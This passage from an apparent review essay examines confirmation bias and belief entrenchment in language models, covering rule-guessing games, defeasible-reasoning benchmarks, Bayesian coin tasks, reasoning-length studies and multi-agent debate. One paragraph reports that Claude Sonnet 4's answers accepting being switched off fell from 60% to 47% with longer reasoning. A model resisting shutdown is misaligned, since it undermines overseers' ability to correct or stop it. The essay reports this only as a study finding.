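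Jhaveri and colleagues checked for this by giving three Qwen3 models a list of equally likely rules, telling them the rules were equally likely, and allowing only four tests per game. A higher ratio of contradicting to fitting tests still correlated with more success (correlation 0.34). But when a special prompt raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, its success rate stayed at 79%. Jhaveri and colleagues attributed this to the game being easy, which left little room for a better strategy to improve results. The extra contradicting tests may also have been no more informative than the fitting ones they replaced. Since the candidate rules and their probabilities are known in this version, the researchers could compute the expected information of every test and use that instead of the ratio.

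Another source of error is that the ratio is calculated as if the model's stated guess were its only hypothesis. When Jhaveri and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for its guess ten more times from the same point in the conversation, the new guesses agreed with the original about 82% of the time, so some tests that appear to contradict the guess may fit another rule the model was considering.

### Remedies borrowed from psychology

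Two prompts designed for people also helped language models, mainly those that think before answering. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick a feature of the example and try a triple with the opposite feature. Dual-Goal tells it to look for two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't, so a "no" gives the model an example of the second rule.

With thinking, Think-in-Opposites raised the success rate by an average of 12 percentage points and Dual-Goal by 15. Without thinking, Think-in-Opposites raised it by 6 points, while Dual-Goal lowered it by 6. Jhaveri and colleagues report a rise from 42% to 56% as their main result, which matches the average for the thinking models alone.

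More contradicting tests can't fully explain the gains. With Think-in-Opposites, QwQ-32B solved 59% of games instead of 50%, but its ratio hardly changed. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 11% to 16% while its ratio fell from 0.25 to 0.17. The prompt may also help by drawing the model's attention to separate features of a triple, which would improve its guesses whichever tests it chose.

The effect carried over to a second game, the Blicket test, which psychologists developed to study causal reasoning in children. The player places objects on a machine and must work out which ones switch it on and by what rule. Think-in-Opposites raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B with thinking from 57% to 86%. The average gain was 9 percentage points across all the thinking models and close to zero without thinking.

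Jhaveri and colleagues then trained models on tests the models had written under the Think-in-Opposites prompt, and removed the prompt. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 41% to 64% at the number game and from 57% to 77% at the Blicket test. Qwen3-8B showed no significant gain on the Blicket test, but it got better at correcting its own mathematics. When told that an answer was wrong and given up to five more attempts, it solved 60% of the problems from the AIME 2025 competition, up from 33% before the training. Qwen3-32B's improvement in mathematics was small and not significant.

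The mathematics result shows that the training helped the smaller model, but not that it helped by reducing confirmation bias. In this task, the model doesn't have to look for evidence against its answer, because the experimenter tells it that the answer is wrong. Training on thousands of multi-turn games might improve later attempts whatever strategy was used in them. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on its own ordinary games would have been a useful comparison.

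### A conclusion that a later fact overturns

A model that has contrary evidence also needs to respond to it correctly. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested this with conclusions that hold by default but that a later fact can overturn. Their software builds a network of facts and general rules, fills it with invented names, and reveals it one fact at a time. It finds the correct answer at each turn by tracing which paths through the network remain open.

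A short conversation built from their sentence templates could begin with three facts. The Zibber is a tool, tools are generally made of titanium, and objects made of titanium are generally heavy. The question is whether the Zibber is heavy, and the answer at this point is "yes". The software would then add facts such as these:

| New fact | Correct answer | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The Zibber is made of titanium. | Yes | Strengthens it |
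| The Zibber is an exception to the rule about titanium objects. | No | Weakens it |
| The Zibber is also red. | No | None |

The second fact is a defeater. It leaves the general rule about titanium in place but stops it from applying to the Zibber.

The invented names keep the model from answering from memory, as it could if asked whether penguins fly. As a result, the belief being tested is one the model formed a few lines earlier, from the text alone. A model might defend a belief from its training more firmly or less firmly than one it has just formed.

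Sadhu and colleagues look at turns where the model's last answer was "yes", whether or not that answer was right. Their bias gap is

bias gap = accuracy after supporting updates − accuracy after defeating updates

A gap of 0 means the model is equally accurate after supporting and defeating updates, and a gap of 1 means it is always right after supporting updates and always wrong after defeating ones. The table gives results for conversations like the one about the Zibber.

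| Model | Right after supporting updates | Right after defeating updates | Bias gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.01 |

These models date from 2025 and 2026. Sadhu and colleagues tested ten configurations in all, on default rules and on hierarchies in which a category inherits properties from a broader one. They found a significant gap in 17 of the 19 comparisons they could test, and describe confirmation bias as near-universal.

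Thinking nearly removed the gap for Qwen3-32B. Most of the change came from defeating updates, where its accuracy almost tripled, and the rest came from a drop of about 10 points after supporting updates. The prompt requires a one-word answer, so with thinking off the model has to apply a chain of up to 20 rules and exceptions without writing anything down. Thinking may have helped simply by letting it write out the steps. But thinking doesn't always remove the gap. OpenAI built GPT-5-mini as a reasoning model, and its gap was as large as the gap Qwen3-32B had with thinking off.

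### What else could produce the gap

The model's previous answer remains correct after a supporting update but not after a defeating one. Several faults besides confirmation bias would therefore produce the same gap in scores. A model that always answered "yes", one that repeated its last answer, or one that understood general rules but had never learned to apply exceptions would score perfectly on the supporting updates and zero on the defeating ones.

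These explanations come apart when the model rejects a claim and then receives good evidence for it.

| Explanation | Supports an accepted claim | Defeats an accepted claim | Supports a rejected claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Habit of answering "yes" | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Failure to apply defeaters | Right | Wrong | Usually right |
| Repeating the last answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

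Sadhu and colleagues leave the last column out of their analysis, although the conversations include such turns, for example when a less reliable expert says that a rule doesn't apply and a more reliable expert then corrects the claim. The published gap therefore doesn't show whether models favour what they believe or favour "yes". Sadhu and colleagues could probably find out from answers they already have.

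Researchers could separate confirmation bias from mere repetition by putting all the facts in one prompt, without the model's earlier answers. A model that was repeating itself should then improve, but one that can't apply defeaters (facts that undercut a conclusion) would still fail.

GPT-5.1 gave the right answer after 71% of defeating updates in the hierarchies, compared with 3.5% for default rules, so it doesn't simply say "yes" to everything. Sadhu and colleagues suggest that default rules are harder because their updates are more varied, with competing experts and misleading distractions.

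The instructions also differ. Under the hierarchy prompt, the model must answer "no" if something blocks the property for the item in question. Under the default-rule prompt, it must judge whether the information supports the claim and answer "yes", "no" or "unknown", which the prompt doesn't define. An exception to a rule doesn't establish the opposite: the Zibber could be an exception to the rule about titanium and still be heavy for some other reason, so a careful reader might answer "unknown". If a model did so, the benchmark would mark it wrong and add the error to the bias gap, even though the model had given up its belief.

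GPT-5-mini may have done this often. Another measure covers stretches of conversation in which the correct answer changed between the first turn and the last. GPT-5.1 wrongly ended on its own first answer in 43% of these stretches, compared with only 2% for GPT-5-mini. If GPT-5-mini had kept answering "yes" after most defeating updates, its figure should have been much higher. In the hierarchies, where the prompt explains when to say "no", it was right after 99.7% of defeating updates.

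The ambiguity can't explain all the wrong answers, because Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B with thinking saw the same undefined options and usually gave the intended answer. But only the models that kept answering "yes" resisted the evidence, and the published accuracies don't distinguish them from models that switched to "unknown".

### Calling an update "weakening" and keeping the answer

After each answer in the conversations about default rules, the model is asked whether the update strengthened the claim, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly chose "weakening" for 95% of defeating updates but gave the right answer about the claim itself for only 20%. On at least three quarters of these turns, it therefore identified the update as weakening the claim but still answered wrongly about the claim. Sadhu and colleagues call this pattern "know-but-don't-output" and say that the models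 continue to answer "yes".

Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, may be a less clear case than its 85% correct labels and 15% correct answers suggest. It also chose "weakening" for 84% of negative-sounding updates that changed nothing because an earlier fact had already defeated the claim, so it may have been reacting to words like "not" and "exception" without working out what they implied. Qwen3-32B without thinking may have done the same, since it chose "weakening" for 80% of real defeaters and 79% of the updates that changed nothing. GPT-5-mini mislabelled only 7% of the updates that changed nothing, so it could tell the two kinds apart. If it was also answering "unknown", as its other results suggest, its labels and answers were consistent.

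The order of the questions affects the labels too. Sadhu and colleagues normally ask about the claim first, so a model that has just changed its answer to "no" can infer that the update was weakening. When they reversed the order for six models, Gemma 4 31B's correct "weakening" labels fell from 97% to 26%, and Qwen3-32B's from 80% to 41%. They conclude that the original figures overstated how well these models understood the updates when they answered. They didn't test the reversed order on GPT-5-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, the models with the largest differences between labels and answers.

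When the order of the questions was reversed, the models also became worse at labelling supporting updates. The share that Qwen3-32B correctly labelled "strengthening" fell from 75% to 31%. A model limited to one-word answers may use the first question as a step towards the second, and it is easier to judge a fact's effect after working out what now follows.

When the questions were changed from their usual order, the gap rose from 0.67 to 0.82 for Qwen3-32B and from about zero to 0.26 for Gemma 4 26B. So the usual order didn't create the gap in general, but the gap's size for a given model depends heavily on the format of the prompt.

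### Evidence that should shift a belief by degrees

A defeater should reverse a model's answer, but most evidence should only make a claim somewhat more or less likely. A model can therefore err by changing its confidence too much as well as by not changing it at all.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, measured both errors by showing models 100 flips of a biased coin and asking for a prediction after each one. They compared the probability that the model gave to heads with the Bayesian estimate for someone who starts with no idea of the bias:

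probability of heads = (1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far)

After four heads in a row, this gives 5/6, or 0.83. After 75 heads in 100 flips, it gives 76/102, or 0.75.

The seven models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Most moved their estimates in the right direction. The smaller models often stayed too close to the middle, while the larger ones frequently went too far and approached 0 or 1 when the coin was only moderately biased. The smaller models' estimates also depended on whether the same flips came one per turn or all in one prompt.

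Some of the overshooting may come from how the question is worded. Samanta and colleagues prompt the model to "Predict the next flip" as heads or tails, and take the token probability of "heads" as its estimate. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best single prediction is always heads. A model that estimated the bias perfectly and then chose the likelier side would therefore put nearly all its probability on "heads" and appear to have updated too much. Asking directly for the share of heads would avoid this problem.

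Even if the larger models update too much, this isn't necessarily entrenchment. The flips create the model's belief and then keep supporting it, so a model that exaggerates all evidence looks the same as one that exaggerates only the evidence that supports its belief. The experimenters could tell the two apart by reversing the evidence halfway. After 20 heads followed by 20 tails, a Bayesian is back at 0.5. An entrenched model would still favour heads, while a model that overreacts to whatever it saw last would favour tails.

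Samanta and colleagues also found that models can infer something correctly without using it well. In one task, the model reads a series of film ratings, works out which of four types of user gave them, and predicts that user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predictions didn't reliably improve as a result. Models show a similar gap in DeReLab between labelling an update and revising an answer, but in the film task they have no earlier answer to defend. A model can therefore fail to carry an intermediate conclusion through to its final judgment even without confirmation bias.

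### Scientific findings measured in decibans

It is hard to say how far a real finding should move a belief, because findings differ in reliability and relevance. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, addressed this by checking models' updates against outcomes over thousands of cases. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in a certain line of cancer cells. The model first gives a probability that the hypothesis is true, then gives a new one after seeing each of up to 16 results from related experiments. The researchers hide the result of the experiment that directly tested the hypothesis and use it as the correct answer.

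They measure each update in decibans, a unit for the strength of evidence. If the odds on a claim go from O₁ to O₂, the update is

10 × log₁₀(O₂ / O₁) decibans

Evidence that multiplies the odds by 10 is worth 10 decibans, and evidence that doubles them is worth about 3. In general, evidence worth d decibans multiplies the odds by 10^(d/10).

| Update | Odds multiplied by | A belief of 0.50 becomes | A belief of 0.90 becomes |
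|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deciban | 1.26 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| 3 decibans | 2.00 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 10 decibans | 10 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| −3 decibans | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

On this scale, unlike in ordinary probabilities, evidence of a given strength produces the same update whatever the starting belief.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026, could distinguish true hypotheses from false ones fairly well. In a random pair of one true and one false hypothesis, Opus 5 gave the true one the higher probability 75% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 74%. Yet their Brier scores were not significantly better than the score from assigning every hypothesis a probability of 0.5.

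The main reason is that the models' probabilities were too low overall. Igoe and colleagues chose hypotheses so that half were true, but most claims about a particular drug, gene and cell line might be false. The models' low starting beliefs may therefore reflect sensible background knowledge that doesn't fit this selection. Telling the models to start from 0.5 improved calibration a little but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

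With more evidence, every model gave a higher average probability to the correct answer. This counts against strong entrenchment, at least on average, but doesn't show that the updates were the right size. To test this, Igoe and colleagues compared updates of different sizes from similar starting beliefs. If an update of 6 decibans is justified, the odds of being true should be four times as high for hypotheses that receive one as for hypotheses whose probability barely changed. The slope of the log odds of being true against update size is 1 for a model whose updates are the right size on average. If the odds only doubled, the slope would be 0.5 and the model would be updating twice as much as it should.

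The models generally updated more than the outcomes justified, possibly because they treated overlapping results as independent. After one experiment on a gene, more experiments on it in similar cells may add little, so a model that counts each one in full will update too much. The models also misjudged which results were relevant. They gave too little weight to results from drugs that work by the same mechanism, and most gave too much to broad summaries that were only indirectly relevant to the hypothesis.

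These findings fit those of Akke and colleagues, who found that models abandoned their earlier views too easily when given new laboratory results. Models in both studies usually erred by overreacting to evidence, which is hard to reconcile with a general resistance to it. Neither study tested GPT-5.1, so its poor result with default rules could still reflect a real resistance peculiar to that model. It could equally reflect a problem with that kind of task.

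### Why a small movement need not be entrenchment

A small change in belief after reading all 16 results may be exactly right, even if it makes the model seem stubborn. For example, a model whose final belief is 1.4 decibans above its first has multiplied the odds by 1.38, which raises a belief of 0.50 only to 0.58.

A rational reader's belief may hardly change because the evidence is mixed. Decibans add up, so eight results worth 3 decibans each in favour of a hypothesis and eight worth 3 each against it leave the belief where it started, even though the reader responded to all 16. The evidence may also be weak. Igoe and colleagues deliberately include unrelated controls and sets of results that provide little evidence about the hypothesis, and a good reader should hardly change their belief in response to either.

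Similarly, a large change in belief doesn't show that a model is open-minded. A model that already leans towards a claim and raises its belief by 10 decibans after a weak supporting result has updated more than the evidence justifies. Entrenchment depends on whether a model treats evidence differently depending on which side the evidence supports, and neither the total change in belief nor the average size of the updates shows this.

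An average can hide this bias. Suppose a model believes a claim and reads two studies, one supporting it by 3 decibans and one opposing it by 3. The model moves up by 6 decibans for the first and down by 1 for the second. If it did this consistently, a line through the two kinds of update, with evidence plotted against update, would have a slope of 6/7, or 0.86, and the model would look almost perfectly calibrated. Igoe and colleagues could detect the bias by computing the slope separately for updates towards the side the model already favours and updates away from it. The first slope would be 0.5 and the second 3.

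## Whether more reasoning makes entrenchment worse

The worry that reasoning models argue themselves into their first opinions covers three separate claims, and each needs a different comparison.

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| Models are entrenched when they reason | Their belief updates against those of a rational agent |
| More reasoning makes a given model more entrenched | The same model on the same questions, with an experimenter setting the length |
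| Training a model to reason changes how entrenched it is | The same base model with and without that training, writing the same amount of text |

The claim that models are entrenched when they reason has reasonable support, but only for reasoning without new evidence. The support comes mostly from the Martingale Scores that He and colleagues measured in models from 2024 and 2025. It is unproven that longer reasoning, or training models to reason, makes entrenchment worse. Studies of reasoning length mostly find a different fault, and the available comparisons between differently trained models change too many things at once to isolate the effect of training.

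The Martingale Scores don't establish that longer reasoning makes entrenchment worse. That would follow if every step pushed a belief further in the direction it leans, but the published scores are averages over all the steps of fairly short chains, and the later steps of a long chain may add nothing. Scalena and colleagues found that confidence usually jumped at one sentence, the commitment boundary, and then stayed high however much more the model wrote.

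### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. They tested nine reasoning models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, and compared reasoning lengths in two ways. In the controlled setup, they prompted the model to use a certain amount of reasoning, such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. In the natural setup, they had the model answer each question five times and ranked the answers by reasoning length.

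The controlled setup, which requests a given length, is better evidence that length causes mistakes. Ranking natural answers to the same question by length keeps difficulty constant, but a model may write more because it got confused partway through. On logic puzzles that require matching people with jobs and positions, accuracy fell more consistently with natural length than with requested length, as one would expect if confusion explained some of the long answers.

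Three of the tasks bear on entrenchment:

- Counting with distractions. The prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability or snippets of code, and asks how many fruits there are. With the probability statements, Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% when it reasoned at length.
- Predicting grades. The model estimates a student's grade from lifestyle data. Hours of study are the best guide, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its estimates depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Showing it examples of other students and their grades largely prevented this.
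- Familiar paradoxes. A question describes a room of people in the style of the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, and then asks only how many rooms there are. Models often recognised the paradox and tried to solve it. With larger budgets, Opus 4 and R1 got more answers wrong.

The paradox questions come closest to entrenchment because the model relies on a prior assumption about the kind of problem it faces. Gema and colleagues tested this explanation further by adding irrelevant puzzles to the prompt, which made the paradox harder to recognise. Accuracy rose, most of all for o3.

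In the other two tasks, longer reasoning led models away from a good first answer. An entrenched model would have kept that answer, so its accuracy would have stayed the same while its growing confidence made its Brier score worse. When accuracy falls with length, some answers must have changed from right to wrong, which alone is evidence of drift rather than entrenchment in the first answer. This applies even to the paradoxes, where the models may have become more attached to their assumption about the problem, but Gema and colleagues measured only the answers. In the logic puzzles, the longest chains showed too much second-guessing.

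Researchers also asked models questions that have no correct answer, including how the model would feel about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and hardly changed for R1. If longer reasoning generally strengthened a model's usual answer, all three shares should have risen.

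The same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests at every reasoning length, so long reasoning isn't always harmful. But *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning lowered performance on questions that depend on factual knowledge, where a model can't work out a missing fact by thinking.

### Stopping now or continuing

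To find out whether a model would do better by stopping at a given point in a chain, an experimenter must compare the chance that its answer is right if it stops there with the chance that its answer will be right if it continues. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) calls the first probability the commitment and the second the verdict. This use of "commitment" is unrelated to early commitment, which concerns when an answer stops changing.

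gain from stopping = P(right if stopped now) − P(right if it continues)

Suppose two chains each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer. If the model stopped now, it would be right 75% of the time in the first chain and 25% of the time in the second. Stopping would raise accuracy by 25 points in the first and lower it by 25 points in the second, even though a forecast of the final result is 50% for both.

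An accurate forecast of the final result already accounts for everything the model might write next, so it always has the martingale property, meaning that its average stays constant as the model reasons. This is true whether further reasoning helps or harms, so a constant average is not evidence that long reasoning is safe.

Zhou and colleagues measured the harm directly by giving competition mathematics problems to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Every 512 tokens, they copied the reasoning so far and forced the model to answer from the copy. The model already had the right answer at 379 of these points. They let it continue reasoning four separate times from each one, and continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

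All 379 answers were right to begin with, so continuing could only preserve or lose them, and the 3.6 points measure the harm from reasoning for longer, not its net effect. The harm was concentrated in a few problems, and in 348 of the 379 cases all four continuations kept the right answer. Even a stopping rule that knew the correct answers and picked the best moment in each chain would have improved this model's overall accuracy by only 1.8 points.

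### Why accuracy can fall when no answer gets worse

Researchers often plot accuracy against reasoning length using only the chains still running at each length. If three of four chains currently have the right answer and two of the correct ones finish, accuracy among the remaining chains falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. Accuracy falls here because the model finished the easier problems first.

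Zhou and colleagues split the change in accuracy between two lengths into two parts:

change in accuracy = change in the answers of the chains that continue + change caused by other chains finishing

The table shows both parts, in percentage points, for chains between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens long.

| Model | Accuracy among running chains | From changed answers | From chains finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
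| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

In every model, the chains that continued changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The apparent decline came entirely from which problems were left. This may also partly explain why wrong answers often come with longer chains than right ones, a pattern described in the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026). It can't explain Gema and colleagues' results with requested budgets, because their study used the same questions at every budget.

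The gains are evidence against strong entrenchment in mathematics, at least for these small models, because a model that only defended its early answers would not have improved. But the experimenters forced those early answers, sometimes in the middle of a calculation, and such guesses hardly count as beliefs. The results might differ for beliefs about politics or the future.

### Length and confidence

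A model can become more entrenched without changing any answers, so studies of confidence are more relevant than studies of accuracy. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that longer reasoning raises confidence without making the answer more likely to be right. Everything the model writes after its first hypothesis is conditioned on that hypothesis. The paper argues that if the model's stated confidence depends on how much of the text supports the hypothesis, confidence can only stay the same or grow.

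The argument assumes that the first hypothesis never changes, which is the main thing an experiment on entrenchment would need to test. Scalena and colleagues saw gpt-oss-20b settle on an answer and then abandon it in many mathematics chains. Even if the hypothesis stays fixed, confidence might not rise. If 80% of each paragraph supports the hypothesis, the share of supporting text stays at 80% as the chain grows. Confidence would rise only if the later text were more one-sided than the earlier text.

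The experimental evidence is also hard to interpret. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reviews a study by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident. Accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high. This is a serious calibration failure, but the gap could have widened because the answers got worse, without any rise in confidence. To show entrenchment, the experimenters would need to measure the model's first belief on each question and test whether it moved further in the same direction as the budget grew.

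### Answering the same question again

Having a model answer the same question repeatedly is a simple way to test whether its own output changes its beliefs, because the earlier answers contain no new arguments. *From Drift to Coherence* asked Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, to give a series of answers to one multiple-choice question. Before each answer, the experimenters recorded the probability the model assigned to each option. Averaged over many series, these probabilities drifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled.

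In 2024, Falck and colleagues reported violations of the martingale property on artificial tasks such as generating random numbers, and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. The newer result suggests that on ordinary questions the violation may be temporary. When the experimenters put five independently sampled answers in the prompt, most of the early drift disappeared, possibly because the samples show the model how uncertain it is.

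This drift is not necessarily entrenchment, because the average probabilities can move away from the favoured option as easily as towards it. A stable average is not necessarily good either, since a model can give a wrong answer the same high probability every time. The paper also acknowledges that a stable average is not enough to show that the martingale property holds.

An average can stay stable while individual series move a lot. The standard illustration is Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. Suppose an urn with three red balls and two white ones represents a belief of 0.6 in "red". The belief becomes 4/6 (about 0.67) after a red draw and 3/6 (0.5) after a white one. The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, so the martingale property holds exactly. But each draw makes its colour more likely next time, and after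 many draws the belief can end up almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

A model that treated its own answers like this would take each answer as evidence that the answer was correct. If the claims it gave a probability of 0.6 were true 60% of the time, updating on a single meaningless draw would worsen its expected Brier score from 0.240 to 0.247. The Martingale Score would not detect the problem, because the expected change in the belief would still be zero.

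### Updating over the rounds of a game

*From Drift to Coherence* found that beliefs became more stable with repetition, but *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that updating got worse over repeated rounds. The second paper tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three games, including a simplified form of poker and a two-choice game played repeatedly against an opponent with a hidden strategy. For the two-choice game, the researchers trained probes to read the model's estimate of the opponent's strategy from its activations, and compared each change in this estimate with the change Bayes' rule required.

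The correlation between actual and required updates fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 in the two-choice game and by the third turn in the other two games. The updates also became too small. The opponent's first and most recent moves were easier to recover from Llama's activations than the moves in between, so the model may have lost track of some of its evidence.

A model that underreacts to all evidence is as slow to strengthen a first impression as it is to drop one, so the finding is closer to belief perseverance than to entrenchment. Part of the decline could also come from the probes, which might underestimate beliefs close to certainty. Such beliefs become more common as evidence accumulates.

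We can also learn little from this result about the effect of longer reasoning. In the two-choice game, the researchers prompted the model to reply with a single letter and read its activations before it wrote anything. In later rounds, the model had a longer history to read but did no more written reasoning than in earlier ones.

### Recovering from a wrong turn

More reasoning can help a model undo a mistake in its own text rather than lock it in. At 90 of the points where the 1.5B model had a correct answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a passage in which the model appears to notice an error and names a wrong answer as the correct one. When they forced the model to answer immediately, it gave this wrong answer 64% of the time and the right answer 32% of the time. When they let it continue reasoning, it ended with the right answer in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% without the inserted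 passage.

So the model repeated the mistake if it had to answer at once, but seldom defended it when it could keep working. In *TopoBench*, by contrast, models often failed to recover from an inserted wrong commitment. The mathematics chains had already reached the right answer, so the model could return to it, while the puzzle-solving models may have had nothing correct to return to.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that long inputs made two models reason less and seemed to suppress their checking. When the experimenters added a line at the end of these shortened chains telling the model to check everything again, both models solved more olympiad mathematics problems. The gain was larger when the experimenters also removed the long input. The extra reasoning evidently corrected more conclusions than it spoiled, though it might help less after a chain that was already thorough.

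### Debate as a martingale

In a debate between copies of a model, each copy sees the others' answers and can revise its own. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models this as a version of Pólya's urn in which the new balls come from other copies. Each copy has a weight for every possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the copy adds one to an answer's weight for every copy that gave that answer.

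Suppose an agent's belief in the correct answer is 0.6, and the average belief among the agents it listens to is also 0.6. On average, 60% of the answers it sees will be correct, so its expected belief stays at 0.6. Choi and colleagues prove that under this condition the belief in the correct answer is a martingale. Individual debates may end in agreement on a right or a wrong answer, but on average they don't increase the agents' belief in the correct one.

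If the agents' average belief in the correct answer stays flat during a debate, they have learned nothing useful from each other. The flat average resembles the property that He and colleagues want models to have, but that property allows a rational agent's belief in the correct answer to rise, as it should if the agent is learning anything.

The term "martingale" therefore covers several different results in this literature, and they are easy to confuse.

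| Quantity whose average stays constant | What that means |
|---|---|
| Belief in a claim, over true and false claims (He and colleagues) | No predictable entrenchment or other drift |
| Probability of each answer under repetition (*From Drift to Coherence*) | The model is stable, whether right or wrong |
| Belief in the correct answer during debate (Choi and colleagues) | Debate doesn't bring the agents closer to the truth on average |
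| Forecast that the final answer will be right (Zhou and colleagues) | Nothing, because an accurate forecast always behaves this way |

The theorem can't show that debate is useless, because its agents count answers and ignore arguments. Choi and colleagues therefore also ran debates between five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on seven sets of questions. The copies' average individual accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round. A vote among their initial answers was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 71.1% after three. Voting probably became less accurate because it works best when the voters make different mistakes, and debate tends to make their mistakes more alike.

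In one variant of the debate, an agent kept its answer whenever that answer matched the previous majority. After five rounds, this raised accuracy from 70.8% to 75.2%, still slightly below the accuracy of voting without debate. Keeping an answer can improve accuracy when there is independent reason to think the answer is right.

Later papers try to make debate move agents towards the correct answer. Whether debate helps depends on whether the agents can recognise a better answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that giving more weight to confident agents makes belief in the correct answer tend to rise, provided that more confident agents are more likely to be right. That condition is hard to meet, because some models' stated confidence tracks their accuracy poorly. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) instead trains models to criticise other agents' answers better, and finds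 that this improves debates over several rounds. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the neutral result with a 2025 proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote under other conditions.

### What training a model to reason changes

DeepSeek R1 had the lowest Martingale Scores of the six models that He and colleagues tested. V3 is the best comparison for R1 because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. With chains of thought and no system prompt, R1 scored 0.050 on r/ChangeMyView and V3 scored 0.116. R1 also scored lower on forecasting and paper review.

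This could be an effect of training, but the scores measure the change per step, and R1 may divide its reasoning into more steps. If the fitted line crosses zero at 0.5, a slope of 0.10 multiplies a belief's distance from 0.5 by 1.61 over five steps, and a slope of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.63 over ten. Two models could therefore end up about equally entrenched even though one scored half as high. Comparing only the first and last beliefs in each chain would remove this problem.

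Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes use the same trained model, so comparing them tests the effect of reasoning separately from that of training. In Sadhu and colleagues' experiments, thinking almost removed Qwen3-32B's bias gap on default rules. When the correct answer changed during a conversation, the model wrongly ended on its own first answer 48% of the time without thinking and 3% of the time with it. But in Jhaveri and colleagues' rule-guessing game, thinking made the Qwen3 models choose more tests that fitted their guesses. Neither study compares long and short reasoning, so they can't show how entrenchment changes as a chain of thought grows.

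GPT-5-mini had reasoning training and still showed a large gap on default rules, though none on hierarchies. This is some evidence against the claim that reasoning training removes the bias, but some of the model's errors may be answers of "unknown". There is also no version of the model without reasoning training to compare it with, so the training could have reduced a larger bias, left it unchanged or created it.

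Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the kind of training. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested models on questions about videos, including some that the footage couldn't answer. In one pair of models, the thinking version declined to answer the unanswerable ones 4 to 13 percentage points more often, but in another pair, thinking made the model worse at declining. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that longer reasoning badly hurt an audio model before training and brought no clear benefit after ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose with reasoning length, up to a point, after training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer.

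Training also changes how a chain of thought reads, which can make a model look more open-minded than it is. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 chains from 15 models and found that training models to think produced more self-correction, hypothesis testing and admissions of uncertainty. Well-calibrated confidence predicted right answers much better than these behaviours did, and admitting uncertainty was often unrelated to correctness or associated with wrong answers.

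The clearest evidence that training can change how a model's beliefs develop comes from a different kind of training, on code and mathematics. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stayed consistent as its context grew, using questions on which every option was acceptable. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also led to more logical failures. Greater consistency also doesn't necessarily mean less entrenchment, since a model that never changed its beliefs would be very consistent.

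A direct test would train two copies of one base model, one to reason at length and the other on ordinary instructions. Both would then write chains of reasoning of the same length about the same questions, some with known answers. If the copy trained to reason moved further than the other copy in the direction of its first beliefs, and its Brier score worsened as it did so, the training would be the most likely cause.

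## Sycophancy as an explanation

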